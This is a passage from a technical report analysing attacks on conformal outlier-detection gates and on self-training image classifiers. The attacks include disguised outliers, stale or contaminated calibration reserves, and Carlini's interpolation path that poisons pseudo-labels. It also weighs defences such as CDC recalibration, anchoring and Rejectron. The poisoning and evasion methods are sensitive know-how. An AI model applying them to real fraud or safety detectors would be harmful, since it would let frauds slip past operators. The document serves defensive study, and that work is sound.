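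Without an attacker, the effect is probably small because very few normal examples enter the dictionary. The measured false-positive rates do not show whether this is true, because the second test was rarely active. It flagged something in 9% of runs at 1% contamination and 31% at 50% contamination.

A second reserve would restore the guarantee if the gate never used it and the attacker could not see it, because the dictionary would then be independent of the examples that WARDEN uses to judge closeness. An attacker who can observe which payments WARDEN flags might still learn something about the second reserve over time, so its secrecy would need protection too (own analysis). Treating all examples symmetrically instead looks impractical here, because the operator would have to work out, for every new payment, how the dictionary would have developed if that payment had been in the reserve.

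### Choosing when to inspect the dictionary

The guarantee for each batch may not hold at a moment the operator chooses after seeing the data, and an attacker can influence that choice by making something look wrong. A time-uniform guarantee would hold at all moments simultaneously, including the one the operator chooses.

For the number of wrong entries, such a guarantee is easy to obtain (own analysis). It requires normal examples that are independent of one another and a reserve that is not among the unlucky 5%. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality from a single bet to a running series of bets, then shows that with probability at least 95%,

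wrong admissions after t batches ≤ 0.652t + 30, for every t at once.

After 1,000 batches this gives 682, compared with a ceiling of 620 on the expected number. An operator could stop at any time and rely on the count.

The share of wrong entries is harder to guarantee. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two streams of fair coin tosses, in which the second stream always shows the next toss of the first. A gambler bets on heads in the first stream, multiplying the stake by 1.5 after heads and by 0.5 after tails. After one toss, the gambler looks at the second stream and bets again only if it shows heads. The average final stake is 1.25, although the bet is fair to anyone who sees only the first stream, so the final stake is no longer a valid e-value.

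A shared reserve can leak information in a similar way. If early normal examples outscore the reserve unusually often, later ones probably will too (own analysis). Wang and colleagues show that ignoring such leaks multiplies the false discovery rate by at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. For 64 hypotheses, this could raise a limit of 0.10 to 0.47 (own arithmetic). Their general fix shrinks each running e-value before the selection rule uses it, for example from e to √e − 1. With that formula, the largest e-value at WARDEN's settings would fall from 72 to 7.5, and the gate would never admit anything because every admission requires at least 10 (own arithmetic).

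These results concern a fixed list of hypotheses for which evidence accumulates, whereas each new batch brings WARDEN new examples. Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024), in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, study a closer setting, in which hypotheses arrive one by one and a procedure may reject a hypothesis at any later step. They prove that their online version of e-BH has the same false-discovery guarantees as ordinary e-BH, at fixed times and at stopping times. A gate that used it could hold an odd payment until later payments supplied enough evidence to admit it. If the dictionary kept every admitted example, the guarantee would also bound the dictionary's expected impurity directly, instead of batch by batch (own analysis). But the small reserve would still be an obstacle. If the procedure gave all examples equal weight, about 14% of everything seen so far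 would have to outscore the reserve before anything entered.

### Outliers that imitate the reserve

Balachandran also tested the gate against an attacker who sees the reserve and the code, and disguises each outlier by moving its features part of the way towards those of the nearest reserve example. The test covered 12 of the 96 settings, with 5% or 10% contamination arriving in bursts, and used 72 runs at each strength of disguise. The last column of the table gives the lowest value that the theorem's limit on impurity could take at 5% contamination (own arithmetic). The calculation uses the detection rate as an upper limit on r, because the detector flags everything the gate admits.

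| Distance moved | Share of outliers detected | Average false-positive rate | Highest measured impurity | Lowest possible limit on impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.615 | 0.058 | 0.008 | 0.24 |
| one quarter | 0.216 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.47 |
| one half | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.83 |
| three quarters | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.98 |

The false-positive rate and the impurity stayed low, as the theory predicts, but detection nearly disappeared. The ungated dictionary was more than 90% wrong at every strength.

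The zero impurities are weak evidence for the gate. Balachandran explains that the disguised outliers no longer score high enough to enter the dictionary, so it is left empty and has no wrong entries. The result also provides little evidence about the other weaknesses described above, because an attacker who wants to complete groups with normal examples, or to bias the closeness test, needs items to enter the dictionary, and this attack keeps them out.

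At the strongest settings, the detector flagged 0.4% of the disguised outliers but 4.5% of the normal examples, so the outliers looked more ordinary than the normal data. The reason is probably that the reserve example nearest to a distant outlier tends to lie near the centre of the normal data, where little looks odd. The preprint's impossibility theorem sets an upper limit on detection for outliers that resemble the most extreme normal examples. It does not predict a rate of 0.4%, although Balachandran describes the remaining detection rate as a floor set by the theorem.

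The attack changed the features that the encoder had already computed, not the pictures or documents themselves, and Balachandran lists attacks on the raw input as untested. Such attacks could not raise the ceiling on wrong admissions while the theorem's premises hold, because the theorem already allows the attacker any features. But testing them could show how much detection an operator would really lose. The loss may be smaller than in the table, since a fraud with almost the same features as an ordinary payment may no longer benefit the fraudster. Turning ideal features into a valid input may also weaken the attack, as Kloft and Laskov suggested for their web requests. On the other hand, the tested attack moved every outlier by the same fraction, whether or not it needed to. A better attack would change each item only enough to avoid a flag, so that the item stays more harmful.

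## When the reserve is out of date or contaminated

The guarantees so far require new normal examples to be exchangeable with the reserve. Balachandran's tests of the gate used current held-out data, but an operator may have only older data, and some of it may have come from an attacker.

### What drift does to the ranks

If the normal population has changed since the operator collected the reserve, old and new examples are no longer exchangeable, because swapping one with the other changes their joint distribution. When new examples tend to score higher, more than one in ten will land in the top tenth of the ranking. Balachandran measured this by setting a detector's threshold on training data, and the false-positive rate averaged 0.194 instead of the nominal 0.10. For 10,000 normal payments a day, that would mean 1,940 false alarms instead of 1,000 (own arithmetic). A threshold set on current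 normal data gave a rate of 0.100.

The main change was in the spread of the features. Shifting the old data to the new average did not help. Correcting both the average and the spread closed about 75% of the gap when the correction used current normal data, but only about 38% when it was estimated from the stream.

These experiments may not show drift over time. Some of the datasets are benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, which splits one collection of pictures into training and test sets. An encoder trained on the training set will tend to make those pictures look more typical than new ones. The figure of 0.194 is therefore weak evidence about how quickly a reserve goes out of date in use (own analysis).

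A stale reserve also weakens the gate. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve whose spread has grown enough to raise the false-positive rate from 0.10 to 0.194. The share of normal examples extreme enough for the gate then rises from 0.6% to about 4.5%, and the average bound on wrong admissions per batch rises from 0.38 to 2.9. The attack with eight bizarre items per batch would succeed in more than half of batches, instead of one in 28 (own arithmetic).

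### Recalibrating on the stream

Balachandran's remedy for the false alarms, CDC (certified decontaminated calibration), sets a new threshold from a recent window of the unlabelled stream. Because the window also contains outliers, CDC estimates how many there are and allows for them, without trying to identify them.

1. Compute the p-value of every example in the window against the old reserve. The raw estimate of the contamination rate is 1 − 2 × (the share of p-values above 1/2).
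2. Add a safety margin to get an upper estimate, π⁺.
3. Set the threshold at the quantile 1 − α(1 − π⁺) + s of the window's scores, where s is a margin for sampling error.
4. Apply this threshold to the next batch, then update the window and repeat.

The estimate works because, without drift, half of the normal p-values exceed 1/2, while obvious outliers have p-values near zero. If 47.5% of the window's p-values exceed 1/2, the raw estimate is 0.05.

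Take a window of 4,000 points and allow a failure probability of η = 0.05. The margin on the estimate is 2√(ln(2/η)/8,000), or about 0.043, so π⁺ is about 0.093. The margin s is √(ln(2/η)/8,000) + 1/4,000, or about 0.022. At α = 0.10, the share of the window above the threshold is

0.10 × (1 − 0.093) − 0.022 ≈ 0.069.

The detector flags roughly the top 6.9%.

With high probability, at most a fraction α(1 − π⁺) of the stream scores above the threshold. Normal examples make up 1 − π of the stream, so even if everything above the threshold is normal, the false-positive rate is at most α(1 − π⁺)/(1 − π), which is at most α when π⁺ ≥ π.

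The preprint reports results for 1,695 runs in which contamination was at most 10% and the old threshold gave a false-positive rate of at least 0.12. With CDC, the rate averaged 0.042 and never exceeded 0.075, so every run met the target of staying below 0.10. However, in the median run, the detector caught only 67% as many outliers as it would have with a threshold set on current normal data, or 63% when the runs were repeated with new seeds. Without the margin on the estimate, the median was 71%, and the false-positive rate still met the target in every run.

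The loss grew with contamination, with the median falling from 0.81 at 1% to 0.75 at 5% and 0.54 at 10%. One reason is that CDC limits the number of flags. If outliers make up 10% of the stream and the raw estimate is correct, a detector with a 4,000-point window can flag only 6.4% of the stream, so it misses at least 36% of the outliers even if it ranks them perfectly. At 50% contamination, which the 1,695 runs exclude, it would catch fewer than one outlier in 20 (own arithmetic).

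### If the contamination estimate is too low

The proof requires the window to consist of independent draws from the same mixture that the detector will face next. It also requires π⁺ not to fall below the true contamination rate. Outliers that look ordinary can break this second premise, because their p-values exceed 1/2 and lower the estimate. Drift can offset this. If normal examples have come to look odder, fewer of their p-values exceed 1/2, and the estimate rises. Balachandran proves that the raw estimate is at least π on average if

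(1 − π) × (1/2 − share of normal p-values above 1/2) ≥ π × (share of outlier p-values above 1/2).

An operator without labels cannot check this, because both shares are unknown.

An estimate that is too low does limited damage, because the false-positive rate is still at most α(1 − π⁺)/(1 − π). Suppose there is no drift and an attacker supplies 30% of the stream with items so ordinary that all their p-values exceed 1/2. The raw estimate is negative, so CDC sets π⁺ to zero, and the bound rises from 0.10 to 0.10/0.70, or about 0.143 (own arithmetic).

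An operator can set a ceiling on the contamination rate as a matter of policy instead of estimating the rate. For instance, designing for at most 10% contamination means using 0.10 in place of π⁺. The certificate then requires the share of outliers to stay below the ceiling but assumes nothing about what they look like. In the 4,000-point example, the detector would flag 6.8% of the stream, nearly the same as with the estimate (this report's calculation). Balachandran regards the guarantee based on a ceiling as the primary one, but tested only the version with the estimate.

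The policy ceiling also holds against an attacker who reacts to the detector, provided the normal examples are independent draws and the attacker sends a fixed number of items per window, within the ceiling (own analysis). However the attacker's items score, the normal examples above the threshold cannot outnumber all the examples above it. The margin s already covers the sampling error of the normal examples.

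For bursty data, Balachandran proves a version that allows dependence within blocks of the stream, as long as the blocks are independent. With 4,000 points and blocks of up to 100, the margin s grows from 0.022 to about 0.4, which is more than α, so the detector would flag nothing. It would need a window of roughly 50,000 points to flag anything (own arithmetic).

The ordinary margin still kept the false-positive rate on target in all 840 bursty runs, with an average of 0.041. This is likely because bursts change how many outliers a window contains but leave the normal examples independent of one another. The estimate comes from the same window, so it changes with the number of outliers (own analysis).

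### Combining recalibration with the gate

Balachandran states that CDC takes over when the gate's reserve is stale, and that the two "compose". The preprint contains no theorem about the combination and no experiment that tests it.

There are two obstacles to combining CDC with the gate (own analysis). First, CDC corrects a threshold at a false-positive rate of 0.10, but the gate admits only examples in the most extreme 0.6% of the ranking. With a 4,000-point window, the margin s is 2.2%, so CDC run at the gate's level would admit nothing unless the window held more than 50,000 points. Second, the gate's proof against attackers relies on evidence that the stream cannot change, whereas CDC takes its threshold from the stream. A combined proof might be possible with a policy ceiling on contamination, but it would have to bound what an attacker can do through the window.

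### Two explanations for the same stream

CDC loses detection partly because drift and contamination can look identical. Suppose that 10% of normal payments scored above some threshold when the operator collected the reserve, and that 1,450 of the 10,000 payments in today's stream (14.5%) do. The increase could come from either drift or contamination.

- **Drift:** all 10,000 payments are normal, but unusual ones have become more common.
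- **Contamination:** 9,500 payments are normal and follow the old pattern, so 950 of them score above the threshold. The other 500 are frauds that look exactly like unusual normal payments.

The unlabelled stream and the old reserve are the same in both cases, so a procedure without labels must behave the same way in both. If the payments have drifted, a false-positive limit of 10% lets it flag at most 1,000 payments, so it can flag at most 69% of the 1,450 above the threshold. If the stream is contaminated, nothing distinguishes the frauds from the normal payments above the threshold, so the same procedure catches at most 69% of the frauds on average. Flagging all 1,450 would have been within the limit in that case, since the false alarms would be 950 of the 9,500 normal payments, or 10%.

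The general proof follows the same steps. Here, the tail means the top α of the old normal population. In the drift case, each new normal example comes from the tail with probability π and otherwise from the whole old population. In the contamination case, the normal population is unchanged, but a share π of the stream consists of outliers distributed like the tail, so the stream is the same mixture in both cases.

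Let q be the share of tail examples that a procedure flags. If the stream is contaminated, q is the detection rate. If it has drifted, a share π + α(1 − π) of normal examples lies in the tail, so the false-positive rate is at least q(π + α(1 − π)). Keeping this at or below α requires

q ≤ α / (π + α(1 − π)).

At α = 0.10, the ceiling on detection is 0.92 for π = 0.01, 0.69 for π = 0.05, 0.53 for π = 0.10 and 0.18 for π = 0.50. In a very large window, a procedure can reach this ceiling by flagging the top tenth of the whole stream, but that rule does not necessarily limit false positives when outliers look ordinary.

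Balachandran compares CDC's overall median of 0.67 with the ceiling of 0.69 and concludes that another certified method could beat CDC by at most a few points on such adversarial data. But the 0.67 comes from ordinary benchmark outliers, not adversarial data. In the example above, CDC with a 4,000-point window would flag about 690 of the 1,450 payments and catch only 48% of the frauds. An unlimited window would raise the share caught to 66% (own arithmetic). The preprint also says the condition on the estimate fails in this example, but by its own definitions the condition holds, because none of the frauds has a p-value above 1/2 (own analysis).

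A few labels would distinguish the two cases. Suppose an investigator checks ten payments chosen at random from the 1,450. If the stream is contaminated, about a third of the 1,450 are frauds, and the chance of finding none in the sample is only 1.5% (own arithmetic). The operator could then keep the old threshold and catch all 500 frauds with a false-positive rate of 10%. If the payments have drifted, the investigator will find no frauds, and the operator can raise the threshold. A stream may contain both contamination and drift, and estimating the proportions would take more labels.

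### Outliers inside the reserve

Outliers can also get into the reserve. If an attacker can only add items, the false-positive rate rises only slightly (own analysis). Suppose a reserve of 1,000 contains 970 normal examples and 30 from an attacker. At α = 0.10, the detector flags a new example only if at most 99 reserve scores are as high. This means at most 99 of the 970 normal scores are as high, which happens for a new normal example with probability at most 100/971, or 0.103. This bound holds even if the attacker has seen the normal examples. In general, contaminating a share of the reserve raises the false-positive bound by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − share), which matches the bound for CDC when its estimate is zero.

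Detection is much easier to damage. If the 30 added items score higher than everything else, they fill the top 2% of the reserve, so a detector with α = 0.02 flags only examples that score higher than some of them. Nine such items in a reserve of 1,500 would stop the gate from admitting any example that scores below all nine (own arithmetic).

In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) prove that contamination makes a detector more cautious if the outliers in the reserve usually score high. They tested several ways of cleaning a reference set on six image tasks. The table shows their average results when 5% of the set were outliers and the target false-positive rate was 0.01.

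| Reference set | False-positive rate | Outliers caught, relative to the unchanged set |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| All outliers removed (an ideal) | 0.009 | 1.96 |
| Highest-scoring 5% removed without labels | 0.036 | 4.16 |
| 50 highest-scoring examples labelled, outliers removed | 0.008 | 1.79 |
| 50 random examples labelled, only the normal ones kept | 0 | 0 |

Removing suspicious examples without labels also removes unusual normal ones, which lowers the threshold and raises the false-positive rate to more than three times the intended level. Keeping only 50 trusted examples instead makes the smallest possible p-value about 1/51, so the detector can never flag anything at a level of 0.01.

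Labelling the 50 highest-scoring examples recovers most of the lost detection. The theorem for this method requires the number of labels to be at most α times the size of the reference set plus one, so 50 labels at α = 0.01 require about 5,000 reference examples. The theorem also assumes that the labels are correct and that the outliers are independent draws from one distribution. Bashari and colleagues leave open how to use a small clean set to clean a larger contaminated one without labels. An operator with a small reserve and a large stream faces this problem.

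*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) shows that trimming without labels works only if the rule keeps contaminated examples less often than clean ones. Suppose 20% of a reference set is contaminated. A rule that keeps 95% of the clean examples and 1% of the contaminated ones reduces the contamination to 0.3%, while a rule that keeps 95% of both leaves it at 20%. I calculated these results from the paper's formula.

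Wang's experiments concern prediction sets, which list possible answers and should include the right one at a stated rate, here 90%. In a simulation with easily spotted contamination, trimming raised the actual rate from 87.1% to 89.5%. The untrimmed rate is close to the 87.5% derived above for a 20% addition of low-scoring examples. A second experiment used census records, with California as the clean population and Texas, New York and Florida as the contamination. Three standard outlier scores could not distinguish the states. The rate was already near 90% before trimming, which changed it by at most 0.05 percentage points.

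These results assume that nobody chose the contamination with knowledge of the reference data or the trimming rule. Wang also notes that, in general, contaminated data alone cannot show how well a method works on clean data. A certificate needs outside information, such as an independent audit sample. For example, if a detector flags at most four of 100 fresh normal examples, the audit certifies with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is at most 0.10 (own arithmetic).

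Deleting examples from the reserve is more dangerous than adding them. An attacker who deletes the 30 highest-scoring examples from a clean reserve of 1,000 raises the false-positive rate from 0.01 to about 0.04 (own arithmetic). *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) shows how to compute a worst-case threshold when attackers can alter a limited number of calibration examples by a limited amount.

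Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, also allow an attacker to insert, delete and relabel examples. They divide the calibration data into separate parts, compute a prediction set from each, and keep the answers that enough parts support. An inserted or deleted example affects only one part, so an attacker must corrupt several parts to change the result. The same design could protect a reserve, but each part would contain fewer examples. Dividing 1,500 examples into five parts would raise the size of the smallest group the gate can admit from nine to 38, even before any vote (own arithmetic).

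All of these methods protect the threshold and rely on other defences to protect the scoring function, although Scholten and Günnemann also split the training data. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) warns that the false-positive rate can exceed α if the data used to train the scoring function is contaminated.

### Where a new reserve can come from

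An operator who replaces the reserve has several sources to choose from, and each requires trust in something different (own analysis).

| Source | What the operator must trust | What happens if the trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Random recent examples, all labelled | the labellers and the random selection | missed frauds raise the threshold and hide similar ones |
| Recent examples, only the highest-scoring ones labelled | the labellers, and that nobody has removed normal examples | removed examples cause false alarms |
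| A source the operator controls | that it resembles current customers | the new reserve is as misleading as the old one |
| An outside supplier | the supplier's honesty | the supplier can choose what the detector misses |
| An unlabelled window with a policy ceiling | the ceiling | the false-positive rate can exceed α |
| Examples the detector accepted as normal | the detector | errors feed back into the reserve |

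The last source fails even without an attacker. Suppose a detector flags 10% of normal examples and the operator builds the next reserve from the rest. That reserve lacks the most unusual tenth of the normal population, so the next threshold flags 19% of normal examples, and the one after that flags 27% (own arithmetic). Labelling the flagged examples and returning the normal ones to the reserve would prevent this.

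*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* proposes testing outside suppliers' data before purchase. The buyer requests a small sample from each supplier, computes p-values against trusted local data, and tests whether the supplier's contamination exceeds a chosen limit. The guarantee limits how often the buyer wrongly rejects a supplier who is within the limit. A reserve would need a guarantee that limits contamination among the suppliers who pass, which the method does not provide. The method also assumes that suppliers are honest and that the outlier population contains no normal-looking data, so it offers little protection against deliberate imitation. If the local data are out of date, an honest supplier of current data may look contaminated (own analysis).

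Organisations could also pool conformal scores without sharing the examples. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes how dishonest participants can shift the threshold by reporting very low or very high scores. In a detector, a threshold lowered this way would cause false alarms, and a raised one would hide outliers.

An operator also needs to know when to refresh the reserve. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) tests a statistic that measures how much of a window the model of normal data fails to explain. The statistic detected sparse contamination well but missed drift in which every point still looked normal and only the mixture had changed. Methods that compare whole distributions detected that drift. Even a perfect detector of change could not show whether the operator should refresh the reserve or investigate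 an attack, because ordinary drift and an attack can produce the same stream.

Frequent refreshing also weakens the statistical guarantee. The gate's ceiling of W = 0.62 wrong admissions per batch holds for 95% of reserves. If an operator collects a new reserve every month, there is a 46% chance that the ceiling fails for at least one of the twelve. To be 95% confident for the whole year, the operator would have to use a ceiling of about 0.80 (own arithmetic). This increase is small compared with the damage a stale reserve can do.

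## Admitting unlabelled data when the model itself is retrained

Balachandran's gate and the recalibration method both leave the encoder and the scoring function unchanged. In self-training, admitted data change the model that scores the next batch, so the scoring function is not fixed and an operator cannot count its errors in advance.

A model called the teacher assigns the pseudo-labels, and a model called the student trains on them and then becomes the teacher for the next round. The admission rule is usually a threshold on the teacher's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any label.

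### Why confidence rises even when the label is wrong

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.6 to "dog" for an image of a fox, and "dog" becomes the pseudo-label. Training penalises the student by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the pseudo-label, which is 0.51 at a probability of 0.6 and 0.01 at 0.99 (own arithmetic). The student can therefore reduce its penalty by assigning a higher probability to "dog", just as it could if the image showed a real dog. After a few rounds, high confidence may show only that the model has trained repeatedly on its own answer.

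Thresholds work reasonably well if the unlabelled data come from the same population as the labelled data. Joo and Klabjan (2024), in *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees*, point out that when the population has shifted, many labels are wrong even above a high threshold. They tested self-training on photographs with artificial corruptions but no attacker. Under the heaviest shot noise, plain self-training reduced a model's accuracy from 3.0% to 0.3%.

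### A path of unlabelled pictures

An attacker can produce the same effect for one chosen picture. In Carlini's 2021 attack, the attacker starts with a labelled picture of the class they want, such as a dog, and a target picture, such as a particular fox. They then add a series of blends that change gradually from the dog into the fox. The model correctly labels the first blend "dog". Training then makes it more confident about similar pictures, so the next blend passes the threshold as a dog, and this repeats until the model labels the fox "dog" too.

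The attack needed to poison as little as 0.1% of the unlabelled data, whereas comparable attacks on fully labelled data, using correctly labelled examples, needed about 1%. But these percentages refer to different data sets. In one of Carlini's experiments, on the image data set CIFAR-10, the poison was 0.2% of the data, or about 100 images, more than twice the 40 labelled ones (my calculation).

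More accurate methods were easier to attack. The attack never worked on MeanTeacher, which had an error rate of about 50%, but it worked easily on FixMatch, which had an error rate of 5%. The more accurate methods are good at spreading labels between similar pictures, and the attack exploits this.

Carlini's main defence looks for pictures whose predictions are influenced by unusually few others. It records the model's prediction for every unlabelled picture after each epoch, or pass through the data. If one picture influences another, a change in the first picture's prediction should be followed by a similar change in the second's an epoch later. For each picture, the defence finds the five others that fit this pattern best and averages their mismatch. The average is large for ordinary pictures, which are influenced by many others, and small for a picture on the attacker's path, which depends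 almost entirely on its neighbours there.

In the experiment with 40 labels, clean pictures had an average mismatch of 0.02, while every poisoned picture had a mismatch below 0.0002. The defence separated the two groups perfectly in every task where the attack had succeeded. Where the attack had failed, the defence still found all the poison but also flagged 0.1% of the clean pictures. The clean pictures that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another. The operator has to train twice, once to find the poison and again after removing it.

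This is a test result, not a certificate, and Carlini expects later attacks to defeat the defence. The defence is also awkward for a system that learns continuously, because the evidence appears only after the model has trained on the poisoned data. The operator would need a saved copy of the model from before the attack (own analysis).

### When neighbours correct the teacher's mistakes

The spread of labels between similar examples is also the basis of a theory of why self-training works. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, call two examples neighbours if small changes, such as cropping or slight distortion, can make them coincide. They make two main assumptions about the population:

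- **Expansion:** any small set of examples from one class has a neighbourhood at least g times as probable as the set itself.
- **Separation:** few examples lie close to an example of another class.

The student is trained to match the teacher's labels and to give neighbours the same label. If the teacher mislabels a small group of foxes, expansion ensures that the group has many correctly labelled foxes as neighbours. The student then cannot fully meet both objectives, and it reaches the lowest training loss by correcting the small group.

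If the teacher mislabels less than a third of every class and g is above 3, Wei and colleagues prove that

student's error ≤ 2/(g − 1) × teacher's error + 2g/(g − 1) × share of examples close to another class.

In the formula, g can be at most 1 divided by the teacher's highest per-class error rate. If g = 6, separation is perfect and the teacher mislabels 10% of each class, the student's error is at most 4% (own calculation). At g = 3, the bound is no lower than the teacher's error rate.

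The theorem also requires the unlabelled examples to be independent draws from the population, and Carlini's attacker breaks this by choosing some of them. If one treats the poisoned stream as the population, the attack violates the other assumptions instead (own analysis). The path connects two previously separate classes, and a blend halfway between a dog and a fox has no clear true label. An attacker could also violate expansion by sending a tight cluster, however small, with no neighbours outside it.

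Even a version of the theorem that allowed for the path would offer little protection, because it would bound only average error, and an attacker who wants one particular fox mislabelled hardly affects the average. If the path raises the share of examples close to another class by 0.1 percentage points, the error bound at g = 6 rises by only 0.24 percentage points (own arithmetic).

### Irrelevant data and chosen data

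Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, prove a result for a simpler, one-round procedure. A teacher trained on labelled data labels the unlabelled data, and the student trains on the resulting data. Their "robustness" is resistance to small alterations of test examples, not to poisoning.

Carmon and colleagues study a model in which each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud, with the clouds on opposite sides of the origin. The student averages the examples after flipping the sign of those that the teacher placed in the negative class. They show that the student can reach a robust error of at most 0.1% with far fewer labels than training on labelled data alone would require, although it needs more examples in total, by a constant factor. The proof requires the teacher's labels to be right only about 58% of the time (my calculation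 from their condition), because averaging a large sample preserves the common signal and removes most of the noise.

The analysis also covers unlabelled data that are partly irrelevant, with the irrelevant part modelled as pure noise. The student can still reach high robust accuracy for any fixed share of irrelevant data, but it needs more examples. If a share π is irrelevant, the number of relevant examples must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − π), so the total grows by 1/(1 − π)². With 90% irrelevant data, the total is 100 times as large (own arithmetic).

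This tolerance does not extend to an attacker, who can make all the bad examples push in one chosen direction. More data from the same stream would not dilute them. Suppose their model has a million features and ten labelled examples are enough for modest ordinary accuracy. A typical example is about 56 times as far from the origin as the centre of its cloud. If 1% of the data are examples at that typical distance, all in the same direction, they contribute more than three times the signal that the proof guarantees (own arithmetic). The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes similar theorems for linear models, which also depend on assumptions about the starting classifier and the amount of unlabelled data.

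Labelling everything once, with a teacher that never changes, has a security advantage (own analysis). Carlini's path works because each accepted blend changes the model that labels the next one. A frozen teacher would label each blend without being influenced by the others, so the label could not spread along the path. But, as with a frozen reserve, an attacker can still exploit existing errors, in this case by finding pictures that the teacher already mislabels and sending many of them. A teacher trained on only 40 pictures will make many such errors.

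### Anchoring a model to its own past

Many systems keep updating the model but restrain it with an anchor. In Joo and Klabjan's method, anchored confidence, the anchor is a record of the model's earlier predictions. For each picture, the method counts the labels from rounds in which the model was more confident than its recent average. The new training label combines the current pseudo-label (weight 0.7) with this record (weight 0.3).

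The table shows the percentage of pictures labelled correctly under three corruptions, each at its heaviest level. Early-learning regularisation is an older method that discourages the model from departing from a running average of all its past predictions.

| Corruption | Before adaptation | Plain self-training | Early-learning regularisation | Anchored confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 3.0 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 22.6 |
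| Impulse noise | 1.8 | 1.7 | 14.1 | 26.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.1 | 1.0 | 16.0 | 25.9 |

Joo and Klabjan prove that the record becomes reliable for a picture if more than half of the confident predictions about it are correct on average and the errors in different rounds are independent. If 80% are correct, the chance that a wrong label leads in the record after 100 confident rounds is at most about 0.0015. If 60% are correct, the bound rises to 0.41 (own arithmetic).

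The independence assumption is hard to defend when each model learns from the previous model's labels. The majority condition can also settle the record on a wrong label, if the model confidently gives a picture that label in most rounds (own analysis). Once Carlini's path has reached its target, each further round adds another vote for the attacker's label. The anchor would therefore slow the attack at first but later help to preserve its result.

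A further theorem, for linear models, bounds the loss that remains after one round of training. Within that round, anchoring reduces only the bound's term for noise in training, not the term proportional to the share of wrong pseudo-labels. Joo and Klabjan extend the bound to many rounds and argue that anchoring should also lead to fewer wrong labels later, because it tightens the bound in each round. But a tighter bound does not ensure a smaller error. The theorem also uses a mixing weight that depends on the unknown best model, while the experiments used 0.3 throughout (own analysis).

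### When the frozen source is wrong

A frozen source model is a stronger anchor, since nothing in the stream can change it. ROID, a method for adapting image classifiers while they are in use, penalises the squared distance between the current parameters and those of the source. In tests reported in *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), the source's accuracy fell from 76% on clean images to 1.3% on the hardest level of a benchmark with changing corruptions. ROID still pulled the model towards the source with the same force.

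The paper's remedy multiplies the anchor's strength by a reliability score,

reliability = 1 − normalised entropy of the source's predictions.

The normalised entropy is 0 if the source puts all its probability on one label and 1 if it spreads the probability evenly over all labels. On the hardest level the entropy averaged about 0.74, so the reliability was 0.26 and the anchor was 3.8 times weaker than usual.

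According to the method's accompanying proposition, the training objective no longer depends on the source if the source's predictions are completely uniform. The proof substitutes a reliability of zero into the formula, but it does not show that the model then learns correct labels. In the experiment, the reliability never came near zero.

The gate's measured benefit is also small. With a ResNet-50, a standard image network, the full method reduced the average error by 1.05 percentage points compared with the best earlier method. The paper attributes about 1.00 of those points to other components and only 0.04 to the gated terms. In another test, the researchers added noise to the source model's weights. As the source's clean accuracy fell from 75% to 12%, the method's advantage grew from 0.23 to 1.17 points. But the reliability score fell only from 0.84 to 0.78, so the gate probably did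 not cause much of this growth (own analysis).

A source that is confidently wrong has low entropy, so the gate treats it as reliable. The paper tested this by permuting the source's classes. With a ResNet-50, the method performed about as well as plain ROID, but with a vision transformer its error was 1.14 points higher. The paper leaves for future work a gate that responds to correctness rather than certainty.

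An attacker may be able to exploit the gate (own analysis). The system calculates the reliability from the incoming batch, so an attacker can loosen the anchor by filling a batch with pictures that confuse the source model. Suppose the other parts of the training objective pull on the parameters with a force of at most G. With ROID's anchor at strength 2, the model settles no farther than G/4 from the source. With a reliability of 0.26, it can settle 3.8 times as far away, and with a reliability of zero there is no limit. A fixed anchor does not have this weakness, but it keeps pulling the model towards the source even when drift has made the source useless. The G/4 limit also applies only to the parameters, not to the predictions.

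Resetting the model to the source, as Kloft and Laskov proposed for their detector, can also increase error. On the hardest level with a vision transformer, ROID had an error of 76.0% without resets and 84.0% with an adaptive reset rule. With a ResNet-50, the same rule reduced the error from 86.1% to 84.6%, even though that source was less accurate. The quality of the source therefore does not fully explain when resets help.

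### Rejecting examples on which good classifiers disagree

None of these anchors comes with a bound on mistakes under arbitrary contamination. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves such a bound for a classifier that may decline to label some examples. Its algorithm, Rejectron, takes n trusted, labelled examples and a batch of n unlabelled ones. An attacker who knows the trusted data, the classifier and the code may replace any part of the batch.

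1. It trains a classifier h on the trusted examples.
2. It looks for another classifier in the same family that agrees with h on every trusted example but disagrees with it on more than a share B of the batch.
3. It rejects every example on which the two disagree, and repeats the search on the rest.
4. When it finds no more such classifiers, it labels the remaining examples with h.

Suppose the trusted data contain no foxes and the batch contains thousands. Some classifiers that fit the trusted data will label the foxes as dogs, and others will label them as cats. The trusted data give no basis for choosing between these classifiers, so Rejectron abstains from labelling the foxes.

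To prove the bound on errors, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true labelling rule belongs to the family, so it agrees with h on every trusted example. If the accepted examples that h mislabelled made up more than a share B of the batch, the true rule would be a classifier of the kind described in step 2, and the algorithm would not have stopped. A separate argument limits false rejections. The algorithm never rejects a trusted example, so it should seldom reject new examples from the same population.

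With probability at least 1 − η, mislabelled examples and false rejections each make up at most a share B of the batch if

B = √(2d·log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/η)/n.

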